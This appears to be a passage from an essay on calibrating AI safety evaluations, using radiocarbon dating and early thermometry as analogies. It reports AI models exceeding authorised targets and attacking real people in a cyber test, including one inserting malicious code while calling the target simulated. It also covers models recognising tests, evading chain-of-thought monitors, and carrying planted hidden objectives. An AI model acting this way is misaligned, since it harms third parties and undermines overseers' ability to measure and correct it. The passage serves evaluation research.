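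The rule assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/N. The rule also assumes that the N results are independent. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks ten times each has 1,000 results, but if a model either always or never fails a given task, the effective N is 100 and the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%. The limit applies only to situations like those in the sample.

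Williams and colleagues were more cautious about new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. For about 700,000 conversations, these assumptions give a limit of 29 per million, nearly seven times the limit from the simple rule. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's conversations. The main evidence that it could have found one is that it would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they checked.

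According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Evaluators could oversample conversations in which they expect trouble and then adjust for the oversampling. They also need tests designed to provoke rare failures.

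A zero on such a test has the same limitation. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. If the test had 100 independent attempts, Astra's true rate could be as high as 3%. That limit would be too low if the model behaved better because it recognised the test. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

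### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness creates an error that depends on the model being measured. If a model recognises a share *a* of the test runs as tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it takes for real use and in none of the others. If it recognises half of an evaluation's runs as tests, its measured rate is 10%. If its successor recognises 90% of them but is otherwise the same, the measured rate drops to 2%, though users would see no difference. Evaluators can't correct the score by dividing it by the share of runs the model took for real use, because they don't know that share. A model may recognise a test without writing this down.

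Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues compared three signs of awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that this may be an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests |
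| The model's reasoning discusses how it will be graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. The traditional tests were recognisable from their exam-style questions and from requests such as writing an answer to a file named solution.py. The first row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can do so may not consider the possibility while working.

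More recent figures come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Forkast reports that Apollo found explicit awareness of alignment testing in 43% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast gives a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The drop for Sol may mean that it recognised fewer tests, or only that it mentioned them less often.

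OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November 2026. Among the main findings that Mowshowitz lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. This makes the share *a* harder to estimate just as the share appears to be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but similar scores can't show whether the model's behaviour in real use has changed.

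### Tools, formats and settings

A safety score can also change when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Companies often place a model inside a scaffold, which is software that divides up its work, gives it tools or checks its answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations.

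On average, two of the scaffolds made little difference, each lowering the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. One let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. The third scaffold lowered the share by 7.3 points. It split a question into parts, sent them to separate copies of the model and combined the results.

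Much of this drop may have occurred because the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the separate copies answered an open question. In a related experiment, Gringras changed only the format and found that models scored higher without the options, by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open ones, so these gaps may reflect the scoring as well as the models' behaviour.

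The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the scaffold that split up questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who subtracted the average 7.3 points from Llama 4's score would move it in the wrong direction. Gringras therefore recommends testing each configuration separately. The scaffolds were simple, and newer models have replaced some of those tested, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, but the drop for the third scaffold remained when Gringras excluded that model.

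### An incident as a reference point

Some misbehaviour is serious enough that a single documented case is worth studying. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models on a hacking challenge with internet access when some of them acted against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs, according to the incident report quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project while stating in its reasoning that the person in charge was simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)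 says that no real-world harm resulted.

Nine of 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 36%. But this rate comes from one challenge, run with Mythos 5's cyber safeguards switched off and with internet access that AISI no longer allows as standard, so it can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 behaves this way in ordinary use.

AISI then replayed the incident with an AI model simulating the internet, so that nothing could reach real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, just before it acted, and added statements to the summary indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 of these statements added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack,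 it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. A safety test based on such questions would therefore have predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often each model attempted to complete an attack on an outside target:

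| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The incident provides a basic check on these simulations. Mythos 5 had attacked in reality, so if it had never attacked in the simulations, they would probably have left out something important. The incident does not show whether 60% is accurate, because it is only one known case, and the new scenarios differed from the original challenge and started after earlier attempts had failed. The models that scored zero have no real outcome to compare with.

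The low rates for newer Claude models are especially hard to interpret because these models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of testing.

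For GPT-6 Astra, the error could go the other way. Its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it may have attacked more often than it would have if the targets had seemed real. But Mythos 5's output had wrongly described a real person as simulated, so such a description doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

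Researchers can also use known incidents to test the systems that search for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the wider scan, so a stricter test would use incidents that the designers had never seen.

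## What to do when no independent record exists

### Where the tree rings end

Laboratories can date samples up to about 55,000 years old, but no unbroken tree-ring record is nearly that long. According to Bard, Miramont and colleagues (2023), in *A radiocarbon spike at 14 300 cal yr BP in subfossil trees*, the year-by-year ring count ends 12,325 years before 1950. Radiocarbon matches between overlapping pieces of wood extend the record to about 13,900 years before 1950. Forests shrank in the cold periods before that, so older wood is rare and hard to link into a continuous record. Bard and colleagues found 172 pines buried along a river in the French Alps and sorted 111 of them into three floating chronologies. Floods had disturbed the trees' growth so much that the team needed radiocarbon to place the three chronologies securely.

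For the other three-quarters of the method's range, scientists use materials that are worse than wood in at least one respect.

| Material | Where the calendar age comes from | Where the carbon comes from | What researchers have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corals | Decay of uranium into thorium | Seawater | The coral has not gained or lost uranium or thorium, and the amount of old carbon in the local seawater is known |
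| Stalagmites | Decay of uranium into thorium | Dripping water, which picks up old carbon from limestone | The share of old carbon stayed the same |
| Layered lake mud | A count of yearly layers | Leaves, twigs and insects | No layers are missing or miscounted |
| Sea mud without layers | Climate changes matched to a Greenland ice core | Shells of tiny sea creatures | The climate changed at the same time in both places, the ice core's dates are right, and the old carbon in the seawater is known |

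Corals and stalagmites take in uranium but very little thorium as they grow. Because uranium decays into thorium at a known rate, researchers can use the thorium to date them without using carbon-14. However, their carbon did not come straight from the air, which makes it harder to calibrate radiocarbon dates against them.

*NotCal04* (van der Plicht, Beck and colleagues, 2004) describes how researchers corrected for old carbon in a stalagmite from the Bahamas. They could compare the part that formed between 11,000 and 16,000 years ago with the existing calibration curve, and its radiocarbon ages were about 1,450 years too old. They subtracted 1,450 years from every measurement, including those from parts more than 40,000 years old, although nobody knew how much old carbon the water had contained when those parts formed.

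Lake Suigetsu in Japan needed no such correction, because the leaves and insects in its mud had taken their carbon from the air. Researchers counted 29,100 yearly layers in the mud. But they had only one core, and each layer they missed would make everything below it seem a year too young. They estimated that the error at the bottom was no more than 2,000 years.

The lake and stalagmite records usually agreed to within a few hundred years for the past 26,000 years, but differed by up to several thousand years before that. Charcoal from Chauvet Cave in France has a radiocarbon age of about 31,000 BP. Its calibrated date was 31,000 BC using the lake record, 36,000 BC using sea mud from the Cariaco Basin off Venezuela, and 38,000 BC using the stalagmite.

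Van der Plicht and colleagues showed that the constant correction of 1,450 years, an obvious possible source of error, could not explain the largest differences. To bring the stalagmite into agreement before 32,000 years ago, the correction would have had to be negative, which is impossible because it accounts for old carbon added by the limestone. There had to be an error elsewhere, perhaps in the layer count or the uranium dates, but the comparison could not show which record was wrong.

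### The curve that was not for calibration

The IntCal group therefore ended its 2004 curve at 26,000 years ago and published the older data separately as NotCal04. That paper gave a best estimate of the underlying curve, allowing for a different error in each record. Some of these errors were estimated at more than 2,000 years, yet the curve's margin of error was surprisingly narrow.

The margin was narrow because the method assumed that the records' errors would partly cancel. If six records are each independently wrong by about 1,000 years, their average is wrong by only about 400 years (1,000 divided by √6). But a shared error would not cancel, and two of the six sets of records in NotCal04, from the Cariaco Basin and the sea off Iberia, took their calendar ages from the same Greenland ice core.

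Van der Plicht and colleagues asked researchers to call NotCal04 a "comparison curve" and not to calibrate with it. Some calibrated with it anyway. According to Science's *Radiocarbon Dating's Final Frontier* (2006), the Cambridge archaeologist Paul Mellars used the middle of the NotCal04 range to convert dates from 19 early human sites between Israel and Spain. He concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans had overlapped in Europe for about 6,000 years instead of 10,000. Other researchers then asked van der Plicht if they could use the "Mellars curve". A reply to Mellars, *Archaeology progress and pitfalls in radiocarbon dating*, objected that his calibration and interpretation were misleading in some cases.

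Mellars answered that archaeologists could not suspend the study of human origins for five years, and that even an agreed curve would be only the best estimate at the time. Richard Fairbanks, an isotope chemist at Columbia University, was equally impatient. His team published its own curve, built from corals and reaching back 50,000 years. IntCal members protested that competing curves would confuse users.

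Mellars had a point, because the uncalibrated dates were known to be too young. All three records in the Chauvet example made the charcoal at least 2,000 years older than its raw age. But the length of an overlap depends on the difference between two dates, and the records gave different corrections at each end. He could have calculated the overlap with each record separately and published the range of results. His figure was close to current estimates of about 5,000 years, but nobody could have known that from NotCal04.

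### How later records closed the gap

The 2009 curve reached 50,000 years. By then, as Reimer describes, researchers were taking the calendar ages of the sea mud from a uranium-dated stalagmite in Hulu Cave, China, rather than from the Greenland ice core. The 2013 curve added radiocarbon measurements from Hulu Cave itself and more from Lake Suigetsu. In the 2020 curve, the Hulu Cave record is the main basis for everything older than the tree rings.

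Researchers later abandoned some of their original assumptions. They had treated the effect of old carbon in seawater as constant, but comparing the Cariaco mud and corals from Barbados with tree rings of the same age suggested that the effect had dropped abruptly during cold periods. The group left the affected data out of the 2013 curve and replaced the constant with an ocean model in 2020. In 2004, van der Plicht and colleagues had also treated the few old corals as reference points, because they were the only records of that age to meet the group's standards. The 2020 curve leaves out corals older than 25,000 years because many of the measurements varied too much.

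The main check on the older records has been whether different kinds of evidence agree. Bronk Ramsey warns that this can never catch every problem, particularly where only a few records exist. The records are also not fully independent, because the ocean model that corrects the marine data uses measurements from Hulu Cave. Bronk Ramsey expects wood to eventually dominate the whole curve. Kauri trees from New Zealand swamps already provide some wood dating back 55,000 years, but they form only floating chronologies.

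### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Researchers could compare most of these records with tree rings somewhere along their length, but the makers of early thermometers had no established scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name).

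One remedy was to mark every thermometer at a fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But to check that water always boils at the same temperature, you need a thermometer that already works. In fact, water in a clean, smooth vessel can get several degrees hotter than 100°C before it boils.

Even thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between. NYU's notes reproduce these readings from Chang's book, in degrees Celsius:

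| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which thermometer liquid is right, you need to know how each liquid's volume depends on temperature. Discovering that by experiment requires measuring the temperature with another thermometer, and you would need to know whether that one is right too. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement (nomic means "relating to laws of nature").

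One way to avoid the circle is to make the intermediate temperatures by mixing. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a post about the book, gives the example of adding one part boiling water to 99 parts freezing water and calling the result 1 degree. This works only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which again nobody can check without a thermometer.

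In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, since an object can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed noticeably at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside them. This was a good reason to prefer air to mercury, but it did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, because they could all have shared the same error.

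Chang's general answer is what he calls epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains it, people start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. The first standard of temperature was the human sense of hot and cold, and people trusted early thermometers because the liquid usually rose when things felt hotter. Later they trusted the thermometer over the sensation. If you move one hand from cold water and the other from hot water into the same lukewarm bowl, the bowl feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. The thermometer gives a single reading, which makes better sense. Scientists then used ordinary thermometers to study gases, and used what they learned about gases and heat to define a better scale.

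In Chang's process, each new instrument relies on only part of what the old one indicated and can be used to correct the rest, so the reasoning isn't viciously circular. But the corrections are not guaranteed to lead to the true value. The process works best when the new instrument depends on a different principle and so has different faults.

### Whether calibration can settle a dispute

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that calibration could settle a dispute about whether a new phenomenon exists. His main example in *Changing Order* (1985) was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But to know that, they needed to know whether there were gravitational waves strong enough to detect,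 which was the point in dispute. Collins called this loop the experimenter's regress.

Weber's critics tried to break the loop by feeding small electrical pulses of known strength into the bars. Their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. But real gravitational waves might have affected the bars differently, in which case success with the pulses would prove little. Collins argued that any calibration assumes the artificial signal acts like the real one, and that people who disagree about the phenomenon can also disagree about this assumption.

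Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history of experiments, replied that the critics had other evidence. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the recordings were actually hours apart. So Collins was right that the pulses alone could not settle the matter, but physicists still had good reasons to reject Weber's claim.

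Later gravitational-wave researchers used artificial signals more strictly. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning it was a test. The exercise showed that the whole team, as well as the instrument, could find a signal of that shape.

### Planting a property in an AI model

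Auditors who report that an AI model has no hidden aims also have no independent record to check their verdict against. Asking the model doesn't help much, since a model with a hidden aim may deny it. But researchers can train a model to have a particular aim and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They can then check the auditors' answer against the known aim, just as Libby checked his first radiocarbon dates against wood of known age.

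In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to give whatever answers it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The fourth team failed. It could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

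Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Automated auditors can make many more attempts. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the aim in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

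These rates help to show how much a clean audit should lower your suspicion of a model. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and an auditor who catches 42% of such aims and never raises a false alarm finds nothing. Your estimate should fall only to about 6%, or to about 9% if the auditor catches only 13%. Evaluators also need to test auditors on models with nothing planted in them, because an auditor who reported a hidden aim in every model would have a perfect detection rate.

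The main objection is the one Collins raised about the electrical pulses. Planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually create them by training the model briefly on one subject, which can leave obvious traces. They may instead be harder to find if the researchers have also trained the model to deny them, since a natural aim might come with no such training. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, behaviours planted by training on invented documents were easier to find than those planted by training on example conversations.

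A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of planted aim it was measured on, and nobody knows how similar natural aims are. Evaluators can plant the same aim in several ways and see how much the rate varies. They can also test auditors on misbehaviour that arose by accident in older models, such as the calculator hacking that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Those cases are natural but a biased sample, because they include only misbehaviour that somebody has already found.

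### Comparing models without a benchmark

Evaluators can also use planted properties to test a scoring tool. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that must choose between AI models for advising citizens. No suitable safety benchmark exists in Norwegian, so the agency has no right answers to check the models' answers against.

Their tool, SimpleAudit, gives separate jobs to three AI models. The auditor plays the part of a user and holds a short conversation with the target, which is the model under test, based on a written scenario. The judge reads the conversation and gives it a mark from 0, for a critical failure, to 4. The overall score runs from 0 to 100:

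score = 100 × (sum of the marks) / (4 × number of scenarios)

SimpleAudit also reports the share of scenarios marked 0, because a good average can hide a few severe failures.

Gautam and colleagues set three requirements for such a tool. It must respond to a known difference in safety, its scores must depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and those scores must be stable when someone repeats the test.

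To create a known difference, they used "abliterated" models, whose developers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests while leaving other abilities largely intact. They compared each one with its unaltered version at three sizes, running both ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. They measured the separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run of the unaltered model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Ten runs of each model make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means that 98 pairs were in the right order. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, the values were between 0.89 and 1.00.

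This is a strong result on a fairly easy test. A thermometer that can distinguish ice from boiling water might not distinguish 40 degrees from 45, and the models an agency is choosing between may be that close. Abliteration also affects only refusals, so a tool that detects it might still miss unintentional errors in medical advice.

### Measuring the influence of the target, auditor and judge

For the second requirement, Gautam and colleagues calculated a figure called partial η² (eta squared) for each of the three roles:

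partial η² = variation due to the role / (variation due to the role + unexplained variation)

The results were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator, so 0.52 does not mean that the target accounted for 52% of the total variation. If the three effects don't overlap, the target accounted for about 38% of the total, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, and 36% was unexplained.

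The target therefore mattered most, as required, but changing the auditor or judge could also change the scores considerably. When Gautam and colleagues analysed only the unaltered models, the target still came first at 0.86, but the auditor was close behind at 0.73, and their uncertainty ranges just touched.

The strongest auditor, GPT-5, pushed all the unaltered models towards low scores, which almost eliminated the differences between them. That would be useful for finding weaknesses, but the agency wants to compare models, so it needs an auditor of roughly the right strength rather than the strongest one.

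The judge has to recognise severe failures. Gautam and colleagues compared smaller judges with GPT-5 on the same conversations. The smallest judge gave a pass or a "low" severity rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it rated the conversations again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, but no person checked whether GPT-5 was right.

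### How stable ten runs are

To test stability, Gautam and colleagues compared the average of all ten runs with averages of fewer runs. For the unaltered models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. They concluded that scores were stable to within about one point after ten runs.

That conclusion is too optimistic. An average of nine runs leaves out one of the ten, so its distance from the ten-run average is always one-ninth of the missing run's distance. A distance of 8.3 points therefore shrinks to about 0.9, whatever the scores are. A more useful measure is how far the average of ten new runs would typically be from the long-run average. If the runs are independent, that is about 8.3 divided by √10, or 2.6 points.

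The tool is still stable enough for some comparisons. Gautam and colleagues used it on two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, with 36 Norwegian scenarios and ten runs of each model:

| Size, in billions of parameters | Borealis | Gemma 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 42.3 | 35.3 | 7.0 |
| 27 | 43.7 | 37.6 | 6.0 |

At the largest size, each model's score had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. The 6-point difference therefore has a 95% range of roughly 2 to 10 points, so Borealis probably scores higher in this set-up. At the smallest size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

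### What such a score can be used for

The agency can use these results to say that Borealis did better than Gemma 3 on these scenarios, with this auditor, judge and settings. The largest Borealis model had critical failures in 15.3% of scenarios, compared with 22.8% for the largest Gemma, but it had more than Gemma in the scenarios about language. An agency that cares mostly about language might reasonably choose Gemma.

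The agency can't treat 43.7 as a level of safety. In a separate experiment with a different judge and settings, the largest Gemma model averaged about 44 on the Norwegian scenarios, compared with 38 in this one. If the required minimum were 40, the model would have passed only in the separate experiment. Gautam and colleagues say the scores do not establish legal compliance, cover every hazard or certify a model for use. They also took no steps against evaluation awareness.

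Comparing two models' scores still depends on the judge treating both models alike, which an AI grader failed to do with Gemma's and Qwen's biology answers. Gautam and colleagues argue that most disagreement between good judges cancels out in comparisons, but they did not measure how much. Having people mark a sample of conversations from both models would test whether the judge treats them alike.

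The three requirements can at least expose some bad measures. Gautam and colleagues applied them to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that gives each conversation 38 scores. The score for "concerning" behaviour met all three. The score for bizarre behaviour depended mainly on the target but could not reliably distinguish abliterated models from unaltered ones. The score for "admirable" behaviour depended on the judge at least as much as on the target.

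### Labelling scores and keeping the evidence

Archaeologists write "BP" after a radiocarbon age and "cal BP" after a calibrated one, so readers can tell the two apart. AI scores have no such convention, so a score of 43.7 looks the same whether or not anyone has compared it with an outside record. When no such record exists, evaluators could label the score "uncalibrated" and list the scenarios, auditor, judge and number of runs next to it.

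A label may not stop people from misusing a score, since people calibrated dates with NotCal04 despite its name. Evaluators can make misuse harder by publishing results from two or more judges together. Someone who sees scores of 38 and 44 for the same model is less likely to treat either as its true level of safety, just as someone who sees three dates for Chauvet Cave is unlikely to rely on one.

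Evaluators should also keep the evidence behind each score, for the same reason that laboratories publish uncorrected radiocarbon ages. For every run, SimpleAudit stores the full conversation, the judge's verdict, the identities of the three models, the settings and the version of the scenarios. If a better judge becomes available, evaluators can use it to score both old and new conversations. They can then tell whether a rise in scores came from safer models or a more lenient judge.

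Evaluators can't tell from conversations how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked. They need the model itself, and companies regularly withdraw old ones. A laboratory can remeasure a piece of wood decades later, but evaluators can retest a model only if they keep a copy, which is possible when its developer has released the weights. For the same reason, there is good reason to use an auditor and judge that can be stored this way.

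Current records are much less complete than this. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared format and public database for AI test results. The researchers behind it found that scores on supposedly identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Model providers named the model's serving platform only 2% of the time and disclosed important settings, such as the randomness of its outputs, less than a quarter of the time.

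Each entry in the database has a permanent identifier, and contributors can't delete or secretly replace entries. If two results for the same model conflict, both remain visible, so a later researcher can look for the cause. But contributors may leave fields blank, and they don't have to include the model's individual answers. Accepting incomplete entries makes it easier to collect results, but nobody can re-mark a result submitted without the answers.
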